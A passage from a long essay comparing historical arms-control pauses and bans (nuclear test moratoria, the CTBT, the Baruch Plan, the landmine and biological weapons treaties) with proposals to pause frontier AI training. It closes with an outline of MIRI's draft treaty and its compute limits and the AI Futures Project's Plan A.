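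Moving tests underground had a political drawback as well as a military one. Once the explosions were out of sight, far fewer people campaigned against them, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban. Without the partial treaty, governments might have agreed sooner to the standstill Nehru wanted, or they might have reached no agreement at all and caused several more decades of fallout. The second outcome seems more likely, given how the talks of 1958 to 1961 ended.

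In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, after negotiators had added detailed rules for checking compliance, but both governments had said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

### The comprehensive ban and its position in 2026

The end of the Cold War brought a new series of pauses in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, setting off eight devices together in the Arctic. France announced a moratorium in 1992 but broke it in 1995. Congress imposed a nine-month halt on US testing in 1992, and the most recent US test is still the one carried out on 23 September that year.

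Talks on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in Geneva in 1994. The conference worked by consensus, so India's refusal to support the text blocked its adoption there. Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear technology when it was negotiated, and nine of those ratifications are missing. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The list was meant to ensure that no important state stayed outside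 the treaty, but it also gave each listed state a veto over its entry into force. By August 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026).

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against. Opponents argued that the United States could not be sure its old weapons would work without testing them, and that monitoring could not catch every violation. The first objection has weakened because American laboratories have maintained the weapons for over 30 years with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. These methods are a poor substitute for testing in a country with little test data of its own.

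States have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, counts fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, six of them by North Korea. He says the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere. However, its data cannot always establish whether a test took place. In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. The seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Inspectors have no right to visit the site because the treaty is not in force.

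In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department does not test nuclear weapons, and some people thought he was talking about missiles. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* expected full American tests to lead rivals to test too, which would help them catch up. Killian had made a similar case in 1958.

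The United States had still not made its intentions clear by the autumn of 2026, when it disclosed a large underground explosion in Nevada. Engineers had set off conventional explosives in a big cavity about 300 metres down to learn how to recognise a nuclear test muffled in the same way, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to the allegations against China. American scientists were already studying this way of muffling tests during the first moratorium.

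Russia has said since 2023 that it will not test nuclear weapons unless the United States does. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged nuclear states to keep strictly to their voluntary moratoria. Ulyanov added that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

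### How the pauses compare

| | Battleship holiday | Test moratorium | Partial test ban | Comprehensive ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it halted | New battleships, with exceptions | All nuclear explosions | Tests in the air, in space and under water | All nuclear explosions |
| Who could check it | Any foreign navy | Each side, poorly for small underground tests | Each side, from a distance | A global network, so far without inspections |
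| How long it lasted | 1922–1936 | 1958–1961 | Since 1963 | Adopted in 1996, not in force |
| What it left open | Cruisers, modernised ships, some carriers | Design work and preparations to test | Underground tests | Simulations and experiments without a chain reaction |
| How it ended | Japan gave notice | Moscow resumed testing | Still in force | Most nuclear states still refrain from testing |

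The legal form of a pause does not predict whether it held. The unwritten nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 collapsed quickly, but the largest nuclear powers have now voluntarily refrained from testing for about 30 years, even though the treaty banning tests is not in force. The two cases differ more in how much the parties wanted to test. In 1961 the superpowers were still developing new types of warhead. By the 1990s they had designs they trusted, and American experts could reasonably think that a halt preserved their lead. AI developers in 2026 are much more like the superpowers in 1961, since each new model is supposed to be better than the last.

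### What they imply for a pause on training runs

The nearest equivalent to Hughes's proposed battleship holiday would be a halt to building new large computing clusters, which are also expensive, hard to hide and dependent on a few suppliers. Other governments would have less time to respond to a violation, however. Finke cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt one. A government could also break a pause on training without building anything, by using the clusters that already serve customers.

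Developers would probably respond to a compute cap as navies responded to the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers, by building up to it. They would train models just below the cap and compete on data and algorithms, which it would not cover. Compute would be harder to limit effectively than cruiser size, because a better algorithm might let a permitted training run produce a model as capable as a forbidden one, while no design could make a 10,000-ton cruiser the equal of a battleship. The naval powers took eight years to extend their limits to the number of cruisers. Governments that set a compute cap would have to agree in advance on who could lower it and how quickly.

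Nuclear testing is closer to AI training in one respect, because a test and a training run are both events. Stopping tests made it harder to trust a new weapon design, but even after a successful test, engineers still had to build and deploy the weapon. A training run produces the model itself, which its owner can copy and use almost at once, so a secret run could give its owner an advantage much sooner than a secret test could.

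Countries rushed to test nuclear weapons in 1958 before a testing pause began. If governments announced an AI pause two months ahead, companies would likewise have a strong reason to start their largest training runs immediately, so a serious agreement would have to take effect on signature or cover runs already in progress. It would also have to address preparations made during the pause. The Soviet Union had a series of tests ready when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. During an AI pause, researchers could keep refining their methods on small models while chip makers produced better chips, and the first run afterward could be a much larger step than the last one before the pause.

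Diplomats who found a full AI pause impossible to verify might follow the 1963 test ban treaty and ban only the training runs that outsiders could detect. That would be easier to agree on, and might stop the most dangerous training for a time. But each improvement in algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so more of the training that worried people would become too small for inspectors to detect. Advances in physics did not make underground nuclear tests harder to detect each year in the same way.

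## Sweeping proposals that failed or stayed declarations

Most of the offers described so far led to at least a partial or temporary agreement. Many equally sweeping proposals led to nothing, and a few became treaties that left the most dangerous weapons in place.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials were ready to hand them over to an international body. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, set out how to do it. The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the raw materials for atomic energy, run every plant that could help to make a bomb, and license the harmless ones. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would end up with all of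 them if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. His plan would have ended the Security Council veto over punishments, which Nogee considered the plan's catch. It also left mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* reported the American terms to the Australian government. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only once "an adequate system for control" was working.

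Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. He wanted a convention against atomic weapons first and would consider how to enforce it afterwards, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Controls, beginning with a survey of resources | A ban on making, possessing and using atomic weapons |
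| American bombs | Disposed of once the controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs the system | An international authority that owns or manages dangerous facilities | Two UN committees under the Security Council |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Each government asked the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal where its mines and factories were while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process partway through. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was. Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Joseph Stalin would not accept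 a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in the American lead. Better sequencing would have helped only a little, because only American engineers would have had experience building a bomb.

At the end of December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the American plan to put atomic energy under international control, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then opposed the plan in the Security Council. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Commission closed in 1952.

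Whether the offer was sincere depends on the person and the date. In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* described it as an "early, serious attempt" at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Oppenheimer's group sincerely believed in its proposal, but that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. They mention another historian's view that Baruch designed his version as an obvious propaganda ploy. Historians believe that Moscow never expected Washington to accept Gromyko's plan. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, papers from Stalin's own files suggest that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. The zero option became a treaty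 even though some of the people who devised it meant it as a ploy.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If they are right, dropping the veto clause would not have saved the plan. They admit that this is a single case and that historians have had much less material on the Soviet side.

An AI pause would again raise the problem of which step should come first. If every developer stopped tomorrow, American companies would keep their lead of some months, and a Chinese official could object to that much as Stalin did. If China proposed that everyone delete their most capable models now and discuss inspectors later, Washington would refuse for the reasons it had in 1946. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on what the episode means for superintelligence, suggests that partial, targeted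 enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Later history supports this, since governments did eventually agree on a weaker agency and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But these measures came too late to prevent the arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### General and complete disarmament, 1959–1961

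On 18 September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the UN General Assembly that all countries should abolish their armed forces within four years and keep only police. He added that the Soviet Union would discuss smaller steps if the West was not ready for that. Two months later the Assembly unanimously endorsed the goal of "general and complete disarmament". A committee of ten countries began talks in Geneva in March 1960, but the Soviet bloc walked out in June.

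The two superpowers tried again in 1961. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, met the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September. On 27 July Khrushchev told McCloy that Kennedy's latest speech, on the crisis over Berlin, had "sort of tentatively declared war on us", according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Problems of Disarmament* (1961). The two governments still sent the United Nations a joint statement of principles for disarmament negotiations on 20 September, less than three weeks after Moscow resumed nuclear testing. In the statement, usually called the McCloy–Zorin principles, they agreed that disarmament should be general and complete and proceed in balanced stages under international control.

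NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported that diplomats at the UN regarded the statement as a major breakthrough, but that the two powers could not agree on how to resume the talks or who should attend. Secretary of State Dean Rusk, however, told the White House by telephone on the eve of publication that the text was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to a note in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.

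McCloy and Zorin could finish the statement only by leaving out a sentence, wanted by the United States, that would have let inspectors check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. McCloy argued in a letter that counting destroyed missiles would not show how many remained. Zorin replied that the Soviet Union favoured control over disarmament but not over armaments, which it regarded as spying. The Soviet Union had raised the same objection to Open Skies in 1955, and a statement of principles could not remove it.

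The United States and the Soviet Union submitted detailed disarmament plans to a new committee of 18 countries in 1962. The plans had to cover every weapon and army in the world at once and specify who would keep the peace after disarmament. At each stage, either government could claim that the other was keeping some advantage. Nobody could name a single obstacle whose removal would bring a deal, as people later could with the zero option. The UN General Assembly had endorsed the goal of complete disarmament in 1959, but that vote did not require any government to reduce its forces.

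The talks had some use, because the committee of 18 turned to narrower subjects and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on general and complete disarmament. More than half a century later, that phrase still appears in annual UN resolutions, but no government is working on such a treaty. A joint statement that AI "must remain safe and under human control" could likewise be repeated for decades without leading to a binding agreement.

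### Human cloning at the United Nations, 2001–2005

Almost nobody at the UN defended reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against it. They left out research cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos for study and never implant them. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, both countries had already banned research cloning at home, but they knew a treaty covering it could not win the necessary consensus.

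The United States, Spain and Costa Rica wanted a treaty banning both reproductive cloning and the cloning of human embryos for research. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Roberto Tovar, later made their moral argument to the Assembly's legal committee, rejecting the deliberate creation of human embryos in order to destroy them (United Nations, *Some Delegates Favour Convention Imposing Total Ban*, 2004). An American delegate made the practical argument in 2002, saying that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be hard to enforce where laboratories could legally produce cloned embryos, according to a United Nations press release. This was a reasonable point, and it resembles the case in the missile talks for eliminating missiles rather than capping their number.

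By the autumn of 2002 about 40 countries supported the wider ban, enough to prevent consensus on the narrower one. A year later 45 countries sponsored a draft resolution for the wider ban and 14 sponsored a rival draft. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, an official chronology, records that on 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Islamic countries, asked the committee to postpone the whole subject for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions.

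Supporters of a total ban on cloning believed they had the votes to open negotiations on their terms. But Britain, China and Singapore allowed research cloning and were unlikely to join the resulting treaty. The Associated Press's *U.N. Divided* (2005) reports that the countries seeking a total ban always had more votes, but never enough for a worldwide treaty.

In late 2004 the delegates gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Some governments read that as a total ban, while others thought it left the question open. The British representative called the declaration a weak political statement that would not affect his country's research, and blamed the failure on the intransigence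 of those who wanted to ban all human cloning. Singapore's representative said the original initiative had been "hijacked", according to a United Nations press release.

The wider ban did as much damage to the treaty as a deliberate attempt to wreck it would have done, though there is little sign that anybody proposed it for that purpose. Its supporters thought that a treaty that did not mention research cloning would imply that it was acceptable, and in 2003 members of the German parliament were worried enough about this to tell their government to change its position. The practical loss was smaller than it might have been, because many countries have their own laws against reproductive cloning and nobody is known to have carried it out.

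Campaigners against advanced AI could split in the same way. If several governments were ready to sign a treaty against AI that copies itself without permission, supporters of a general pause might refuse to back it because it would imply approval of everything it didn't ban. Their objection would be reasonable, as Costa Rica's was, but they might end up with neither the narrow treaty nor a general one.

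### The nuclear weapons ban of 2017

When governments that rely on a weapon can block every negotiation about it, other governments can still write a treaty without them. In July 2017, 122 states at a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The Netherlands was the only NATO member that did, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it".

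The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021 after 50 ratifications. Its drafters had avoided the mistake made with the 1996 test ban treaty, which cannot take effect until all 44 named states ratify it. But as a result, the 2021 treaty binds mostly states with nothing to give up, since nearly all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also doesn't specify who would verify that a nuclear-armed state had disarmed, and leaves the parties to designate an authority.

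*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who writes that if most of the world ratifies a ban but the states that make or use the weapon do not, "it would be difficult to argue that the ban is successful". Supporters of the nuclear ban reply that they never expected those states to join soon. They want to make the weapons shameful, so that banks stop investing in the companies that build them and voters in allied countries start to object. Some pension funds have sold such investments, but the nuclear-armed states have kept modernising their arsenals, and China has greatly enlarged its own. Stigma may need more than a decade to work, but so far it has had little visible effect on these states.

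A similar treaty on AI might have more effect. Nuclear-armed states do not need uranium from the nuclear treaty's members, but the leading AI developers need chips, and chip production depends on a few suppliers outside the United States and China. For example, a Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Countries like the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could put pressure on countries that stayed out of an AI treaty by refusing to export to them, although Washington would press them hard to keep exporting.

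### The Biological Weapons Convention

The most important states did join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were its depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's records. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because American officials saw little military use for them, so the United States was willing to accept a ban it could not verify.

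The treaty has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the permanent members have a veto there, which made the complaints procedure harmless to the Soviet Union. Baruch had insisted in 1946 that there be no such veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Some of the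 people involved said afterwards that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could have shown them that they were wrong.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a system of inspections in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. Chemical weapons negotiators had found a compromise on the same worry, but biological inspections are harder because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look very much like one that makes weapons.

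*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War that required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have abandoned. Some unverified bans, such as the one on exploding bullets, work well enough because there is little demand for the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was also unverified, but Soviet leaders wanted the weapons, and a secret programme gave them a capability that the United States had destroyed. Developers want more capable AI at least as much, and it would keep most of its value if developed in secret. An unverified AI ban would therefore be much more like the 1972 convention than the ban on exploding bullets.

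### Landmines

The ban on anti-personnel landmines has done better than the nuclear ban, and for about 25 years it looked like the best argument for making treaties without the great powers. Non-governmental organisations began campaigning for it in 1991. Governments first discussed the issue under an existing convention on conventional weapons, which requires every member to agree. Scharre and Lamberth recount that only 14 states supported a ban there in 1995, and that the members adopted rules that still allowed the mines. Canada then challenged the willing states to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

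The Mine Ban Treaty's central promise is never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", but its definition of those mines leaves mines meant for vehicles legal, including those with devices that can kill a person who tampers with them. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters deliberately put the compromises in the definition so that the rule itself could keep the moral force of being absolute. Anybody drafting a ban on "superintelligence" could similarly hide exceptions in the definition of that word.

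By 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, and they had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, although the treaty had some influence on US policy. In 2014 the Obama administration promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Later presidents cancelled that promise, restored it and then made exceptions. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. Russia has used at least seven types of them in Ukraine since 2022, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Scharre and Lamberth cite.

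In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth wondered whether Russia's neighbours would start to regret giving up anti-personnel mines, which could defend their borders. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans these mines, in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a state at war withdraw until the war ends. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

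The five states that left broke no rules, gave the six months' notice the treaty requires, and were open about their reasons. The ban had held while its European members felt safe, and most of its members elsewhere have stayed. But a state that joined when it saw little use for a weapon may reconsider when an enemy outside the treaty starts using it. Members of an AI pause would face the same decision as soon as an outsider released a model better than theirs.

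### How often sweeping proposals succeed

Proposals that led to agreements are better remembered than those that failed. Many books cover the zero option, but few people have heard of the Soviet proposal, made by Maxim Litvinov in November 1927, that every country abolish its armed forces. Khrushchev made the same proposal for the Soviet Union 32 years later. A Soviet collection of disarmament documents, hosted by the Marxists Internet Archive, lists three proposals on atomic weapons between 1946 and 1948. Nogee found that every plan of that period contained a "joker", a term the other side could not accept.

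This matters for anyone who wants to estimate the chance of an AI pause from history. The figure they need is

success rate = sweeping proposals that became binding agreements ÷ all sweeping proposals

Historians know fairly well how many proposals became treaties, but they hardly know how many were made. Five treaties would mean a success rate of 25 per cent if governments made 20 proposals, but only 2.5 per cent if they made 200, most of them now forgotten.

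Scharre and Lamberth's study comes closest to a list. They collected attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, and summarised them in a table with 44 entries. They count an attempt, whatever its legal form, as successful if states actually held back from developing, building, deploying or using the weapon. The entries are sorted below by the wording of the study's verdicts.

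| Verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| Successful, wholly or for the most part | 24 |
| Some or mixed success | 4 |
| Worked for a time, then lapsed or became outdated | 7 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Well over half of the attempts in the paper's table succeed, yet the paper also calls arms control the exception rather than the rule, citing Coe and Vaynman's research on why it is so rare. The success rate is high mostly because nearly every entry in the table is a rule that somebody adopted. Only one, an attempt to ban submarines, is a prohibition that never came into force. The table omits the Baruch Plan, general and complete disarmament, and the nuclear ban of 2017. It is a reasonable guide to how agreements fare once they exist, which is what it was meant to show, but it gives almost no information about how many proposals become agreements.

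Some of the verdicts are also generous. The Biological Weapons Convention is rated "generally successful, with some exceptions", although one of its founding members ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. One entry rated successful covers five agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, including one from 1979 that never took effect. Another covers all the treaties on nuclear testing, including the comprehensive ban. At least seven of the successes concern weapons that states had little wish to use, or places where they had little wish to put weapons, such as the moon, the seabed and Antarctica.

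The factors that Scharre and Lamberth draw from these cases are more useful than the totals. Building on lists by Crootof and another legal scholar, Sean Watts, they separate what makes states want arms control from what makes it feasible. States want it more when a weapon seems horrible and less when the weapon seems useful, and usefulness matters most. Arms control is more feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and see whether others are obeying, and only a few states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans tend to hold better than rules about when and how a weapon may be used, and that an agreement's legal status makes almost no difference, which fits the history of the testing moratoria.

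Their preference for complete bans is compatible with the cloning case, where the wider ban prevented a treaty. A complete ban is easier to keep once states have accepted it, but it is often harder to get them to accept. Advocates of an AI ban who mention only that complete bans are easier to keep leave out the problem that prevented the cloning treaty.

On these factors, an AI pause does badly in the first group because governments and companies expect enormous benefits from the technology. It does better on the number of countries involved, since two matter far more than the rest. Scharre and Lamberth were writing about military uses of AI, not a halt to training. They warn that "no AI" would be a much vaguer rule than "no gas", and that detailed rules for a new technology soon go out of date. They would rather ban a weapon by its purpose, as governments did with lasers designed to blind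 people. For AI, a ban by purpose would avoid relying on a limit on training compute, which will quickly go out of date, but developers could deny having the banned purpose and inspectors could not measure their intentions.

Their method has limits beyond the choice of cases. They judged each case themselves and did not test the factors statistically. They also took the factors from the same history they are meant to explain. Someone who knows that states gave up a weapon may be inclined to judge that it had little military value, and judging cases this way would make the theory almost impossible to disprove.

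The successes are not independent either. Moscow accepted the zero option and the American demand for challenge inspections within a few months of each other in 1987, under the same leader and largely for the same reasons. Counting them as two successes overstates how often such proposals succeed. It is more accurate to treat them as one case, in which a Soviet leader accepted several old American offers at the end of the Cold War. Open Skies is hard to classify as a success or a failure because it failed in 1955 but became a treaty in 1992.

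The record therefore rules out only the extreme answers. Rivals sometimes accept proposals that were supposed to be unacceptable, so it is not certain that they would refuse an AI pause. But they refuse far more often than the famous cases suggest, so the INF Treaty is not evidence that a pause is likely. The same history could be used to defend an estimate of 2 per cent or 20 per cent for the chance of a pause.

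## What the draft AI agreements would limit, check and end

The two fullest plans for pausing AI come from private research groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, followed in July 2026 with Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together. Earlier, in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a global cap on training compute, and Finke lists several other early proposals.

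### MIRI's draft treaty

An Executive Council would run MIRI's proposed treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The council would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately for up to thirty days. Other states could join the treaty without a council seat, and the council could admit more members later. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is in a delicate diplomatic position, so the drafters suggest that it accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

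Article I forbids superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that ability, so the draft's practical rules limit the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
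| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit would hold developers to the compute levels of several years ago. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models, since copies of many are freely available and nobody could recall them. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine.

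Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

A second limit applies to hardware. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips, although some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

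### A training run measured against the limit

The limits on compute and clusters fit together. A developer could own at most 16 H100s without monitoring. Each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second at low precision, and the drafters assume that half of that capacity is in use.

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

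The developer would therefore need about a week to reach the reporting threshold, so a hobbyist is unlikely to get there by accident. Reaching the prohibited level, 10²⁴ FLOP, would take 100 times as long, or about two years.

A cheat could buy 100 such clusters for about $50 million, put them in different buildings and connect them. If they worked together without losing speed, they would finish the prohibited run in a week. To prevent this, the draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research on this kind of distributed training.

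Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the compute needed after t years to match a 10²⁴ run of today would be

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
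| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

By the fifth year, a developer could match today's largest permitted run in three days on hardware it need not declare, without telling anyone. To keep up, governments would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about one within two and a half years. They would soon be monitoring ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and difficult.

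The threefold figure comes from years when companies could experiment freely, and progress would probably slow under a halt. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A claimed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If so, a compute limit would also slow most of the research that makes the limit less effective. But a single invention can also bring a large gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

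### Research and outsiders

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research too. Governments would control or forbid work on more efficient training methods, distributed training and better AI chips, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They cite American secrecy laws on nuclear research as a precedent. But a nuclear physicist still needed uranium and a factory to build a bomb, while an AI researcher with a much better algorithm might need only chips that are already on sale.

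States outside the treaty would get no AI chips or equipment for making them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort or in an emergency, launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Members would have to limit the damage, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the work stopped. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A training run as large as the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could therefore become a legal ground for an airstrike. The treaties on nuclear tests and landmines give their members no comparable right against outsiders.

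Scher and colleagues admit that "there is not yet political will" for the agreement. They list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. They suggest that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking the chips within their borders. The two governments would then notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits and test verification methods together.

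### Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, and that the race would then resume, perhaps in a worse political climate. Plan A therefore lets AI improve under supervision for some years before pausing. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement.

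Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, describes the sequence in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s the United States, alarmed by several new models, proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts. From the early 2030s companies train more powerful models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use billions of copies of it to study how to make superintelligence safe. They start building superintelligence in 2040, once they are confident they can trust their AI systems. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

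During the slowdown, each country would regulate its own companies and check that the other was doing the same. The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Each could send auditors to the other's sites.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research from MIRI's draft. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would have to publish how they train their most advanced models, including their methods for making them safe, although data centres that serve customers could keep their work private. The hope is that this would speed up safety research. It would also give American methods to China, and in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects Washington to find that unacceptable.

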